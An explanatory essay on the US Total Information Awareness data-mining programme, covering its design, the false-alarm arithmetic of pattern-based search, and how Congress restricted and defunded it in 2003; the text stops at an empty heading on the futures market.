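# Total Information Awareness and whether public backlash ends mass-data programmes

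## What it means for a surveillance programme to end

Total Information Awareness (TIA) was a research programme that the United States Department of Defense began after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It was meant to find terrorists by searching and linking very large stores of records, including visa applications, airline tickets, car rentals, credit card purchases and medical files. John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan, ran it from the Information Awareness Office, which opened in January 2002 inside the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Critics feared the programme would put innocent Americans under suspicion, and in September 2003 Congress cut off its funding.

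Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, a leading opponent of the programme, declared "The lights are out" in Government Executive's *Congress funds Defense, kills Terrorism Information Awareness* (2003). Five months later, in the Associated Press report *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies*, Sniffen (2004) found that parts of the work were continuing in intelligence offices. Steven Aftergood, who follows government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, told Sniffen that the whole business "looks like a shell game".

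Wyden and Aftergood were both partly right. The programme lost its name, office and public budget, but some of the research continued. Whether public outcry ends such programmes or only moves them depends largely on which of those losses counts as an end.

### Why the government wanted to link records

The demand arose from the failure to stop the September 11 attacks. The 9/11 Commission found that facts about two of the hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, were in separate files. The CIA had cables showing that Mihdhar held a US visa and that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles in January 2000. The immigration service had a record of Mihdhar entering the country on 4 July 2001. FBI agents investigating the bombing of the warship USS Cole already knew of a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East, but nobody told them that intercepted communications linked Mihdhar to it.

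An FBI analyst rereading the files in her free time made the connection only in late August 2001. One agent, working on his first counterterrorism lead, then took on the search inside the country, with thirty days to open a case. He checked New York's criminal and driving licence records and the hotel Mihdhar had named on his entry form. On 11 September he sent a request to Los Angeles. The commission thought a search with more resources might have found both men, since they had used their true names, though the investigators would also have needed luck.

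That agent was making a suspect-based search, looking for records attached to a name he already had. In a pattern-based search, an analyst describes behaviour that might come before an attack (say, several people who arrive on student visas, share an address and pay cash for flying lessons), and software looks through everybody's records for a match. The method therefore needs data on people whom nobody suspects. Sniffen quoted Ted Senator, who managed part of the research under Poindexter, as telling contractors, "We must track all the needle pieces all of the time."

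Searching a whole population for terrorists can also flag far more innocent people than terrorists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 terrorists live among 200 million adults, and that a search catches 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 990 terrorists and about two million innocent people, so only about one in 2,000 people flagged would be a terrorist. Further checks could shorten the list, but they would mean looking into the lives of two million people. David Jensen, one of Poindexter's researchers, acknowledged that "high numbers of false positives can result". Some critics still saw a use for the technique. James Dempsey of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, accepted a role for properly regulated data mining on records that the government already held.

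The case of Mihdhar and Hazmi is better evidence for sharing files between agencies than for pattern-based search, because officials had their names but did not pass them on in time. The 9/11 Commission considered "connecting the dots" too narrow a description of what had gone wrong.

Many of these records are metadata, meaning facts about a communication other than its content, such as which number called which, when, and for how long. Metadata is compact and already arranged in columns, so a computer can link it far more easily than it can interpret recorded speech. An analyst with one suspect's number can list everyone the suspect called, then everyone those people called. Analysts can also search the same records for patterns without starting from a suspect.

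### Americans and foreigners

American law protects Americans and foreigners differently. The Constitution's Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court held in 1990 that it does not cover a search of a foreigner's property abroad. Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 1978, after investigations exposed spying on American citizens. The act gives special protection to "United States persons", chiefly citizens and permanent residents.

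A February 2003 law, reproduced in the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *H.J. Res 2 (Public Law 108-7)*, restricted the use of TIA but exempted foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or "wholly against non-United States persons". A programme can therefore lose permission to use Americans' records and lawfully continue using everyone else's. The same software works on both sets of records, which overlap because Americans phone and write to people abroad.

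### How Congress stops a programme

Congress funds government work in two steps. An authorisation gives an agency legal power to run a programme, and an appropriation lets it spend money, usually for one year. Saturno (2023), in *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process*, a guide from Congress's research service, explains that this order rests on House and Senate rules, not the Constitution. Refusing or withdrawing an authorisation is therefore a weak way to stop a programme. If Congress appropriates the money anyway, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, takes the view that the appropriation "carries its own authorization".

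A ban on spending is much stronger. It is a clause in a spending law providing that "none of the funds" may go to some purpose, and it rests on the principle that Congress may permit an activity without having to fund it. The wording has to be negative. *Limitations in Appropriations Measures* (Saturno, 2023) gives an example from the House debate on fortifications for 1910, when the chair ruled out an amendment that all material "shall be of American manufacture" but allowed a ban on spending money on any other material. Such a clause stops only what it names, so its effect depends heavily on how Congress defines the programme.

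Officials who ignore a funding ban can be punished under the Antideficiency Act, which prohibits spending beyond what Congress has allowed. The penalties are workplace discipline and, for wilful violations, a fine, prison or both (Congressional Research Service, *Congress's Power Over Appropriations*, 2020). Price (2018), in *Funding Restrictions and Separation of Powers*, regards the denial of funds as a crucial check on presidents, but says Congress and the executive branch dispute how far it reaches.

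Bans can also expire. GAO's *The Legal Framework*, part of its manual on spending law, presumes that a clause in a yearly spending act lasts only for that year unless Congress signals otherwise with a word such as "hereafter". The TIA ban uses the phrase "this or any other act", which sounds permanent but covers only other spending acts for the same year. On that reading, the ban would have lapsed on 30 September 2004 unless Congress renewed it.

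A limit on deployment is milder because it lets researchers keep building a system but bars agencies from using it until Congress agrees. The February 2003 law that the Electronic Privacy Information Center reproduced was partly a limit of this kind. No agency could deploy TIA or any component of it, or transfer it to another agency, until the defence secretary had described it to Congress and Congress had passed a specific authorisation and a specific appropriation. That July, the two chambers took different approaches. The House bill, printed in the Congressional Record's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), limited deployment, which would have left the office, staff and software in place. The Senate text, printed in the Congressional Record six days later, cut off research money, which would have stopped the research but left existing software intact.

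Congress can also hide funding in a classified annex, a secret document that accompanies a spending law and sets out how agencies are to use intelligence funds. Rudesill (2016), in *Classified Legislation*, counted 124 provisions in 68 public laws, over 36 years, that could reasonably be read as giving such documents legal force. The government has never published one, even with passages blacked out. Few members of Congress read them, although they may do so in a secure room.

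The public text of a spending law can reveal very little. One clause of the defence spending law for 2004, U.S. Congress' *108th Congress Public Law 87*, moves $56.2 million from a general defence account to wherever the annex directs. The public can see the amount and its source, but not what it bought. The same law banned spending on TIA and, in the same sentence, exempted a counterterrorism programme that only the annex describes. The Federation of American Scientists, in *ODNI: Annexes to Intelligence Bills are not "Secret Law"*, accepted a correction that only part of an intelligence annex has the force of law. A committee staff member added that the executive branch follows the rest anyway.

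### Seven things that can survive

A cancelled programme can leave behind its name, office, money, staff and contractors, software, data, and legal authority. Any of these can easily survive without the others, and some are better evidence than others that the programme has survived.

A change of name is the weakest evidence that a surveillance programme has ended. DARPA renamed Total Information Awareness "Terrorism Information Awareness" in May 2003 while the programme was still running. The closure of an office is not much better evidence. In the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003), House and Senate negotiators ordered that the Information Awareness Office "be terminated immediately", but let four lines of its research stay at DARPA.

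Where budget papers are public, funding is stronger evidence that a programme continued, because a new budget line for the same purpose in the same year is hard to explain as coincidence. Overlap in staff and contractors needs more careful interpretation. The Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a small research office for the intelligence agencies based at the National Security Agency, awarded $64 million in contracts in September 2002, a year before Congress cancelled TIA. Sniffen found that at least six of the recipients had also worked for Poindexter. Since these contracts came before the cancellation, they could not have been a way to escape it, and the overlap shows that the two offices hired from the same small pool of specialists.

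Software built for one purpose can be used for another. Jensen built his tools on databases of physics papers and films, where they identified authoritative physicists and predicted which films would take more than $2 million in their opening weekend. Poindexter's staff liked the work because those databases link people, organisations and events much as counterterrorism files do. Data may be central to one programme and almost absent from another. The Associated Press' *Researchers Work on Anti-Terror Program* (2003) reported that the companies with TIA contracts were then using only fabricated records. Legal authority is the easiest part to overlook when a programme ends. If the statute or presidential order behind it stays in force, an agency can restart the programme without asking anyone.

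The last three matter most to the people in the records, because someone whose telephone calls are in a searchable database gains little if the programme only changes its name or moves to another agency.

### Five outcomes

| Outcome | Meaning | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Moved | The same work continues under another name, office or budget | Contracts, budget papers or officials' accounts that tie the old programme's money, people or software to the new one |
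| Rebuilt | A later programme does the same job with new money, staff or technology | A close match in function, together with a gap in time or a separate origin |
| Narrowed | The programme continues with less data or tighter rules | The old and new rules, and audits or court findings that practice changed with them |
| Legalised | A disputed practice continues because a new law openly permits it | The text of the new law, and proof that the practice came before it |
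| Ended | Nobody has documented a continuation of the programme's function | Closure orders, destruction of data, loss of legal authority, and later inspections or leaks that reveal no successor |

A programme can have more than one outcome. A new law may permit a practice while tightening the rules on it, and some parts of a programme may end while others continue. Sniffen (2004), in *Data mining continues amid privacy concerns*, reported that two projects to protect citizens' privacy stopped after the vote in Congress, while research on data mining continued. Judging TIA as a whole would miss this, which is arguably the most troubling detail in the affair.

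The line between "moved" and "rebuilt" is the hardest to draw. A programme has moved only if money, people or software link it to the later work. Similar work elsewhere does not prove a move. *GAO Report Reveals Rampant Federal Data Mining* (Carlson, 2004) reports that GAO's auditors counted nearly 200 federal data-mining efforts, in operation or planned. It would be absurd to trace them all to Poindexter.

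DARPA funds company and university research that is too speculative for private investors, and it runs no intelligence operations itself. Its projects are therefore useful only if another organisation adopts them. The Congressional Research Service's *Total Information Awareness Programs* listed DARPA's dealings with possible users in intelligence and law enforcement among the things for Congress to watch. Handing a project over to an intelligence agency might therefore be a way to evade Congress, or what DARPA had planned from the start.

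### Why "ended" is hard to prove

Researchers can find direct evidence for the other four outcomes, but they can classify a programme as "ended" only by finding no evidence that it continues, and much of the relevant record is secret. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Spending*, defenders of secret intelligence budgets argue that large year-to-year changes in published figures would alert enemies to new programmes and cutbacks. This secrecy hides closures as well as continuations, so an agency that has shut down a programme may be unable to prove it.

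Official statements do not settle the question either. About a week after Sniffen reported the transfers, The Washington Times (2004) reported the Defense Department's position that it had not shared the data-mining technology from its TIA research. Sniffen's account is more persuasive because his sources included congressional and federal officials and people with direct knowledge of the contracts, but the officials would not tell him which projects had survived. Five months after announcing TIA's end, Senator Wyden complained that "Congress is in the dark" about what agencies were doing with people's information (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, *Wyden Questions Ridge on Data-Mining by Department of Homeland Security*, 2004).

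A claim that a surveillance programme has ended is more credible if the programme was public. If it ran openly, under its own statute and with its own published budget, many years without a trace of it are fair evidence that it is gone. The same silence is weak evidence for a programme inside an intelligence agency, because the public would hear nothing whether it had ended or not.

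## How TIA was meant to work

TIA in the strict sense was a project to combine other projects' tools into one working prototype. The Department of Defense described it in the *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program*, dated 20 May 2003, as required by the law that had restricted TIA that February. DARPA wanted the system to give warnings within an hour of a triggering event, using patterns that covered at least 90 per cent of known foreign terrorist attacks. It did not expect a full prototype until fiscal year 2007, which began in October 2006.

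### From an airline ticket to a warning

A "red team" of analysts and other experts would first imagine ways to attack the United States, work out what preparation each attack needed, and list the transactions that preparation would leave behind. The Department of Defense's examples were travelling by air to scout a target, paying for specialised training and buying bomb materials. Analysts would then search databases for each combination of transactions. The department said this differed from searching for anything unusual, because analysts would look only for patterns they had already linked to terrorism.

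Genisys was the project for querying separate databases as if they were one. The records of a single pattern might include a ticket to a city with a likely target in an airline's reservation system, a training fee in a bank's records and a visa form in a government file. Without Genisys, an analyst had to know that each database existed, get permission to use it, and learn its structure and what its terms meant. Genisys software would handle these tasks, put a single question to every database and combine the answers. It would also attach probabilities to uncertain or conflicting entries.

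The department insisted that the records would stay where they were and that nobody planned a "grand database" of Americans' transactions. DARPA had used looser language a year earlier, describing Genisys in its budget papers as an "ultra-large all-source information repository", a phrase the Congressional Research Service repeated. Leaving records in place makes it harder for a thief to take everything at once. It does less for the traveller's privacy, because an analyst who can query every database sees much the same picture as one who has a copy. The department partly conceded this when it wrote that scattered records give people a "practical obscurity", which TIA's tools could remove.

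Much intelligence is prose, such as field reports and news articles, which database queries cannot easily search. Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery (EELD) was meant to solve this. Existing software could pick out the names of people and places, but EELD's researchers wanted to extract relationships too, such as who met whom. Today's language models do this routinely, but it was a research problem then. Other EELD software would link the ticket buyer to more people, places and events, compare the resulting network with known patterns, and learn new patterns from examples.

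EELD began with people or events already under suspicion. The department denied that this was data mining in the commercial sense, arguing that a company looks for habits common to many customers, while an intelligence analyst traces specific links among a few people. But DARPA expected terrorists to adapt by using "sleeper" cells with no known connection to other terrorists. A search that starts from a suspect cannot find such a cell, and this was DARPA's main argument for pattern-based search.

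Scalable Social Network Analysis would examine the ticket buyer's wider circle. Existing methods recorded that two people were linked but not how. The new software would combine data on telephone calls, payments and social contact, and cover much larger groups. Contractors had tested the idea on public information about the September 11 hijackers and found that several measures of their network changed markedly just before the attacks. This is weak evidence for a warning system, because the researchers already knew who the hijackers were, and a single network of terrorists cannot show how often innocent groups change in the same way.

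Human Identification at a Distance relied more on cameras than on records. Its researchers were trying to recognise people by their face, walk or iris at up to 500 feet, in any weather and even in disguise. If the project succeeded, sensors around a guarded building might report the traveller's presence to TIA.

By now an analyst might have a name, a set of links and several possible explanations. Analysts in different agencies would use Genoa II to meet online, set out the evidence for competing explanations and pass those explanations to military and policy staff, who would estimate what might happen next and prepare options for a decision-maker. The system would also keep a record of the reasoning for later cases.

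Genisys Privacy Protection was supposed to control all this access. The Palo Alto Research Center, formerly part of Xerox, was to develop a "privacy appliance", a device that would sit on top of a database under the control of an oversight body. It would remove names before analysis and reveal them only when the evidence justified it and someone with authority agreed. It would also record every query in a log that nobody could alter. The hardest problem was inference, because an analyst can identify a person by combining harmless facts from several sources. The researchers planned to track what each analyst had learned and, at a set threshold, withhold further data until someone approved its release.

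The audit log was the most promising part of this design because it could deter misuse even if the anonymisation failed. The anonymisation had a more basic flaw, since no device can open terrorists' records without also opening other people's unless it has a near-perfect profile of a terrorist. The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) concluded that examining identifiable records while preserving privacy is "fundamentally a contradiction in terms".

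Most of the system did not yet exist in May 2003, as the department's own budgets and schedules make clear.

| Project | Budget, fiscal 2003 | Position in May 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| TIA (joining the tools together) | $9.2 million | Early prototype on a classified network |
| Genisys | $7.0 million | In its first year, with TIA experiments due from fiscal 2004 |
| Evidence Extraction and Link Discovery | $16.6 million | Some tools in use on foreign intelligence |
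| Scalable Social Network Analysis | None | Due to start in fiscal 2004 |
| Human Identification at a Distance | $11.1 million | Nothing ready to pass to TIA |
| Genoa II | $10.5 million | In its first year, with first software due in fiscal 2004 |
| Genisys Privacy Protection | $3.9 million | In its first year, with TIA experiments due from fiscal 2004 |

Poindexter's office also funded translation software, early detection of disease outbreaks, and FutureMAP, a planned market where traders would buy and sell contracts on future events. One kind of contract would pay a dollar if a terrorist attack took place.

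### What the Army was testing

DARPA put its main test site at the Army Intelligence and Security Command's operations centre at Fort Belvoir, Virginia. Eight other organisations, including the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency, agreed to join the experiments over a private network. Analysts tried the tools on live problems, such as finding connections in data from detainees from Afghanistan and assessing intelligence on Iraqi weapons. The Department of Defense called the first results "very impressive" but kept the details secret, so outsiders could not judge them. Of the search tools that worried critics most, only EELD's were running on the network.

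DARPA stated that its research and testing used only wholly artificial records and intelligence that the government had obtained lawfully. The Congressional Research Service reported that the data used at the Fort Belvoir site included information about US persons that intelligence agencies could hold under existing rules, which allowed 13 categories of such information. In a paper attached to the department's report, an Army official acknowledged that a system collecting hundreds of millions of events a day inevitably took in some information about Americans by accident. Filters removed part of it, but analysts would discover the rest only when a search returned it.

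DARPA was testing pattern-based search of everyday purchases, which had alarmed the public, only on simulated data. Its researchers were creating about 10 million fictitious people who telephoned one another, travelled and shopped, generating billions of transactions, and they added behaviour that was suspicious but innocent. Teams playing terrorists then planned attacks and inserted the transactions each plot would need, and university and company researchers tried to find the plots. The department wrote that if the tools could not pick out terrorists "even for simulated data, there is no reason to proceed". The tests had only just begun in May 2003, and DARPA had no results to report.

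The live experiments and the simulation therefore tested different ideas. At Fort Belvoir, DARPA assumed that the government already had the data it needed and that its analysts had to work together better. In the simulation, DARPA tested whether the government would gain from adding private transaction records it did not hold. Good results on detainees' data would not have shown that the tools could find a terrorist among millions of shoppers.

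### Ten million dollars or $137.5 million

Officials and critics gave very different figures for what TIA cost. Edward Aldridge, the under secretary of defense for acquisition and technology, put it at $10 million for fiscal 2003, while the Electronic Privacy Information Center counted $112 million for the same year. The Congressional Research Service traced the disagreement to what each side meant by TIA. The $10 million covered only joining the tools together, while the whole Information Awareness Office, with 16 research efforts, had $137.5 million. DARPA's own budget papers tied eight of those efforts to TIA by name, and their combined $110.6 million is close to the critics' figure. Robert Popp, Poindexter's deputy, put the office's budget at about $150 million in Nextgov's *Groups call for halt to TIA* (2003).

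Aldridge's figure was accurate but misleading, because it covered only the project to integrate the tools, which was useless without them. DARPA's director, Tony Tether, told congressional staff in January 2003 that all the money the office managed counted as spending on TIA programmes. That larger figure, however, includes work that began well before September 11. Project Genoa, the forerunner of Genoa II, was first funded in 1996, and machine translation in 1997. Congress could therefore cancel only the integration project, which would save $10 million, or close the whole office, which would also end much research that had never depended on TIA.

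### The false-alarm problem

Critics doubted that the system could work, however much was spent on it, because false alarms would far outnumber the few terrorists it found. The Congressional Research Service illustrated this by comparing a real trial of credit card fraud detection software with a hypothetical search for terrorists. The table adds a far more accurate test, applied to the whole American population of the time, about 290 million. Its accuracy and the number of terrorists are the same as in the invented example given earlier.

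| | Credit card trial | Congressional Research Service example | A far better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records searched | 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 290,000,000 |
| Wrongdoers among them | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Detection rate | 50% | 30% | 99% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 30% | 1% |
| Wrongdoers found | 50,000 | 1,500 | 990 |
| False alarms | 80,000 | 298,500 | About 2,900,000 |
| Cases to check per wrongdoer found | 2.6 | 200 | About 2,930 |
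| The same, if investigators chose at random | 5 | 200 | 290,000 |

In the terrorist example, investigators would have to check 300,000 people to find 1,500 terrorists. The Congressional Research Service called the example's assumptions optimistic, but the last two rows show that the imaginary test does no better than picking people at random. It flags 30 per cent of terrorists and 30 per cent of everyone else, so terrorists make up one in 200 of the people flagged, the same share as in the database. The example is therefore poor evidence against a test that does better than chance.

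The odds that a flagged person is a terrorist equal the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate. In the Congressional Research Service example that ratio is 1, so being flagged does not change the odds. The much better test has a ratio of 99 and still produces about 2.9 million false alarms. For one in ten flagged people to be a terrorist, a test with the same 99 per cent detection rate could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 32,500. Nobody had shown that a test using travel and shopping records could be nearly that accurate.

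The computer scientists Barbara Simons and Eugene Spafford, who chaired the US policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, made a similar argument to the Senate in January 2003. USACM's *Letter from ACM Senate Committee on Armed Services Leaders* (2003) estimated that if officials screened every American each month, a system that misclassified only 0.1 per cent of records could wrongly identify as many as 3 million people a year. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, objected that this assumes each month's errors fall on different people, whereas someone whose habits look suspicious in March will probably look suspicious in April. They thought the estimate could be up to ten times too high, which would still leave around 300,000 innocent people wrongly identified each year.

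The letter also warned that terrorists who know about the system will try to look normal, and that law-abiding people may give up harmless activities for fear of attracting attention. Better statistics cannot remove this objection.

### Searching in stages

According to the Congressional Research Service, DARPA answered critics by saying that analysts would search in stages rather than simply trawl databases for likely terrorists. They would build templates from past attacks and captured documents, use them to narrow the search, and then apply other techniques one after another. Only someone who failed several checks would become a suspect.

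The arithmetic behind this reply is correct if each test's errors are unrelated to those of the others. Suppose investigators applied a second, equally accurate test to the 2.9 million people flagged by the far better test. About 980 terrorists and 29,000 innocent people would remain, or one terrorist in every 31 people. A third test would leave about 970 terrorists and 290 innocent people.

Repeated testing helps only if the mistakes are unrelated, and in practice they often would not be. If a foreign student shared a flat with other students and paid cash for flying lessons, any test that relied on those facts would flag the student, however many times investigators ran it.

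Jensen and colleagues offered the most careful technical defence of staged searching, though they said they were not defending any particular system. David Jensen had a stake in the question because EELD partly funded his work at the University of Massachusetts. The paper challenged critics' unstated assumptions that software would judge each person separately, give a plain yes or no, and do so only once.

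To simulate an alternative, the researchers created 1,000 groups of five people, about the size of a September 11 hijacking team, and made 2 per cent of the groups terrorist cells. Each person had four links to others, on average two of them within the group. A deliberately imperfect test gave everyone a suspicion score, which tended to be higher for terrorists. The software then replaced each person's score with the average of their own score and those of everyone linked to them. This usually lowered the scores of innocent people who had scored high by chance, because their contacts had low scores, and raised the scores of low-scoring terrorists, whose contacts had high ones. The revised scores separated terrorists from innocent people better than the original scores did at every possible threshold.

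In another version, the software looked up relationships only for the 2 per cent of people with the highest initial scores, then for the people linked to them. Accuracy fell somewhat, but the system needed full records on only about a tenth of the population.

This improved on the critics' model and answered the claim that any such system must collect everything about everyone. But terrorists were far easier to find in the simulation than they would be in reality. About one simulated person in 50 was a terrorist, against one in 290,000 in the example of the far better test. A tenth of the American population would have been 29 million people, and the initial scoring would still have needed some information about everybody. Jensen and colleagues acknowledged other limits. The method gains almost nothing against a lone terrorist. Members of a terrorist cell can avoid calls and payments to each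 other, or create misleading ones. If the initial test makes the same mistake about several members of an innocent group, averaging their scores will make the whole group look guilty.

### The verdict of 2008

Five years after Congress cut off TIA's funding, a National Research Council committee concluded that automated identification of terrorists through data mining was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". The conclusion applied to software that searches large databases for any anomaly that might indicate a plot, not to TIA as a whole. Most anomalies are harmless, so the false leads would overwhelm investigators.

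The committee accepted searches for patterns that analysts had reason to connect with terrorism, either from past attacks or by working out the steps that an attack on a particular target would require. Working out those steps is very close to the red-team method that the Department of Defense described in 2003. The committee also saw a benefit in looking for old methods, since terrorists who abandoned them would have to try unproven ones. A match could suggest where to investigate, but the committee insisted that officials should never arrest or search anyone, or deny anyone rights, because of a match alone.

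On this reading, the committee rejected the popular image of TIA but did not rule out the version described on paper. It doubted, however, that even the permitted kind of search would work well. Banks can refine their fraud software because they soon learn which transactions were fraudulent, and they can clear up most mistakes by telephoning the customer. Counterterrorism analysts rarely learn whether a flagged person was a terrorist, and they have few past cases to study.

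Genisys was meant to join databases, which would introduce further errors. The National Research Council noted that people change their names and addresses, clerks misspell them, and some Americans share a Social Security number with someone else. A system may merge two people's records and create a suspicious pattern that neither person produced, or fail to match a terrorist's records and miss a real pattern.

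DARPA's imaginary population could have exposed a tool that did not work, but it could not have proved that a tool did work, because artificial records contain only the terrorist behaviour that their designers thought to include. The National Research Council concluded that only real data could prove a tool's worth in practice, but that research on a real population's records would itself invade the privacy of people with no connection to terrorism. It still recommended using synthetic data for research, followed by small field trials of any programme that passed a review of its effectiveness and legality. The council's committee found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated the programmes of this kind that agencies were already running.

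## How Congress cancelled TIA in 2003

Congress knew about Poindexter's research well before the public objected to it. According to the Congressional Research Service, in May 2002 the House Armed Services Committee commended DARPA's information awareness programmes and recommended no cuts. Its Senate counterpart wanted to reduce funding for Genisys and the disease-surveillance project. Poindexter described TIA at a DARPA conference in Anaheim, California, that August, but this too drew little protest.

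Three newspaper pieces about the programme appeared within a week in November 2002. On the 9th, Markoff (2002) wrote in The New York Times, in *Pentagon Plans a Computer System That Would Peek at Personal Data*, that the system could become "a vast electronic dragnet". Three days later, O'Harrow (2002) reported in The Washington Post, in *U.S. Hopes to Check Computers Globally*, that officials would be able to search government and commercial databases around the world. Then William Safire, a conservative columnist at the Times, wrote in *You Are a Suspect* that Poindexter had $200 million to create "computer dossiers on 300 million Americans". The word "dossiers" stuck, although the $200 million covered three years of research, much of it on translation, and DARPA was testing its search tools on invented people.

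The Electronic Privacy Information Center's chronology, *Total "Terrorism" Information Awareness (TIA)*, shows how quickly opposition spread. On 18 November a New York Times editorial called on Congress to shut the programme down pending an investigation, and more than 30 civil liberties groups asked the Senate's leaders to stop it through the bill creating the Department of Homeland Security. Senator Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, warned of "a George Orwell America". Republicans objected too. Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa asked the Defense Department's Inspector General to review TIA, saying he could not see why defence money was paying for research on domestic law enforcement. Dick Armey of Texas, the House majority leader, insisted that the homeland security bill did not authorise anything like TIA.

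Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) objected that TIA would gather information about everyone, not just specific targets. He argued that Americans could not rely on the Pentagon's promises about privacy or on existing law.

### Poindexter and the pyramid

Many critics objected to Poindexter as much as to TIA itself. As Reagan's national security adviser, he was central to the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. In 1990 a jury convicted him on five counts of deceiving Congress, and a judge sentenced him to six months in prison. InternetNews' *Terrorist Futures Site Sinks Poindexter* explains that the convictions were overturned on appeal because prosecutors had unfairly benefited from testimony he gave to Congress under immunity. The reversal did not settle whether he had misled Congress,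 and he was now asking Congress to trust him with a system whose safeguards did not yet exist.

EPIC also recalled a directive Poindexter had issued in the Reagan years that extended military authority over computer security to the civilian government and private industry. Congress undid that policy in 1987. Senator Charles Schumer, a New York Democrat, said that if the country needed a big brother, Poindexter was "the last guy on the list" he would choose. In the Department of Defense's oral history interview *DARPA Director Tony Tether*, Tether recalled that the early worry about starting TIA was more about Poindexter than the programme.

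The office's logo, an eye on top of a pyramid gazing at the globe, made matters worse. Robert Popp, Poindexter's deputy, drew it by turning the letters IAO into shapes. Government Executive's *The Logo That Took Down DARPA's Information Awareness Office* (2015) reports that he took the pyramid and the eye from a dollar bill on his desk. Poindexter added a Latin motto meaning "knowledge is power". Popp had designed the logo with DARPA's scientists in mind and later wished he had chosen something more "benign". Reason's *Liber IAO* (2002) noted that by the end of December the office had replaced it with a duller corporate design that still included a pyramid.

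In autumn 2002, the Pentagon ordered Poindexter to avoid public comment because he attracted too much criticism, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Poindexter Quits His Job With a Final Shot*. He understood his programme better than anyone, but he stayed quiet for most of the fight over it.

### What the defenders said

Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, thought the press was overreacting. In remarks to reporters on 18 November, he compared the coverage with earlier alarms over weapons in space and military trials for terrorism suspects (Department of Defense, *Secretary Rumsfeld Media Availability En Route to Chile*, 2002). Two days later Edward Aldridge, the under secretary responsible for DARPA, argued for the programme, saying that finding terrorists meant looking for clues in "a mass of data". He likened the task to picking a signal out of noise (Congressional Digest, *Pentagon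 Briefing on the TIA System*, 2003).

The Department of Defense developed this argument in its May 2003 report to Congress. It said that analysts already had more information than they could handle unaided, and that hiring more analysts would not necessarily help. Software could do the sorting and leave analysts more time to think. The department proposed no changes to privacy law, and it accepted that existing law might rule out using the search tools on some kinds of records.

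The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, argued in *Congress Should not Prematurely Short-Circuit the Total Information Awareness Program* that TIA could give agencies a cheaper way to reach information already available to them. It complained that Congress was restricting a tool before anybody knew whether it worked. That is a reasonable defence of research, but a less persuasive argument for letting agencies deploy the results without asking Congress, which the first restrictions prevented.

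Aldridge also said at the briefing that if the prototype proved useful, the Pentagon would hand it to intelligence, counterintelligence and law enforcement agencies. This admission did TIA the most harm. In March 2003 Paul McHale, the assistant secretary for homeland defense, told a House panel that the military did not expect to run the system and that civilian law enforcement would. Both men presumably meant to reassure people who feared military spying at home, but they confirmed that police might use TIA on Americans.

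### The Wyden amendment

On 15 January 2003, Wyden told the Senate he would offer an amendment to limit the programme (Wyden, 2003, *Office of Total Information Awareness*). The Senate adopted it unanimously on 23 January. The twelve co-sponsors he later listed were all Democrats, but the amendment needed Republican consent to pass because Republicans held the majority. Grassley had drafted his own limit on TIA's funding a week earlier.

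*Making Further Continuing Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2003* (Congressional Record, 2003) would cut off research money for TIA 60 days after the bill became law unless the defence secretary, the attorney general and the director of central intelligence sent Congress a joint report. The report would have to set out spending and schedules, estimate how well such a system would predict terrorists' plans, and assess its effect on privacy. Without a report, the funding could continue only if the president certified in writing both that meeting the deadline was impracticable and that stopping the research would endanger national security.

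Eight months before Congress cancelled TIA, Wyden, its leading opponent, already expected that parts of it might move. His restrictions on deployment also covered "any related information awareness program", any successor elsewhere in the Defense Department, and any component that the department transferred to another agency.

The Pentagon tried to stop the amendment. On 7 February it announced an internal oversight board and an outside advisory committee whose members included Griffin Bell, a former attorney general, and Floyd Abrams, a lawyer known for defending press freedom. Wyden and the ACLU replied that Congress still had to supervise the programme. A coalition of groups had already urged the negotiators to keep the Senate's wording, in the ACLU's *Coalition Letter to the Senate Conferees Urging Support on the Wyden Amendment* (2003). The negotiators extended the deadline from 60 days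 to 90, and President Bush signed the bill on 20 February.

Research continued under the new law. By February DARPA had committed $7.4 million of the $10 million for joining the tools together, and the Congressional Research Service corrected press reports that TIA had ended. EPIC wrongly described the law as having suspended funding, and the Inspector General later made the same mistake. The amendment did achieve disclosure, since the report it required is still the fullest public account of how TIA was meant to work.

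Wyden suspected that someone would try to undo his law quietly. He warned on 13 May, in *Intelligence Authorization* (2003), that he would object to taking up the intelligence authorisation bill, or any other bill, if it weakened the restrictions.

### A new name

The report arrived on 20 May and introduced the name Terrorism Information Awareness. In a footnote, the Department of Defense explained that the old name had "created in some minds the impression" of a system for compiling dossiers on US citizens, and that DARPA had changed it to make clear that the targets were foreign terrorists. But the report still gave the office's mission as countering threats "by achieving total information awareness".

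The new name won over few critics. EPIC headed its notice "Name Changed. Problem Solved", and The Charlotte Observer said in an editorial that renaming a bad project had not improved it. On 24 June Wyden sent Poindexter detailed questions about privacy. DARPA planned to test a face recognition project on databases of at least a million people, and one of Wyden's questions was whether Americans would be among them. Five weeks later he was still waiting for an answer.

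On 14 July Ted Stevens of Alaska, the Republican chairman of the Senate Appropriations Committee, proposed text to cut off TIA's research money. The Senate approved it that week, although the Bush administration lobbied to keep the funding. The House had chosen only to restrict TIA's deployment, so the programme's survival depended on which chamber gave way when negotiators met in September.

### The futures market

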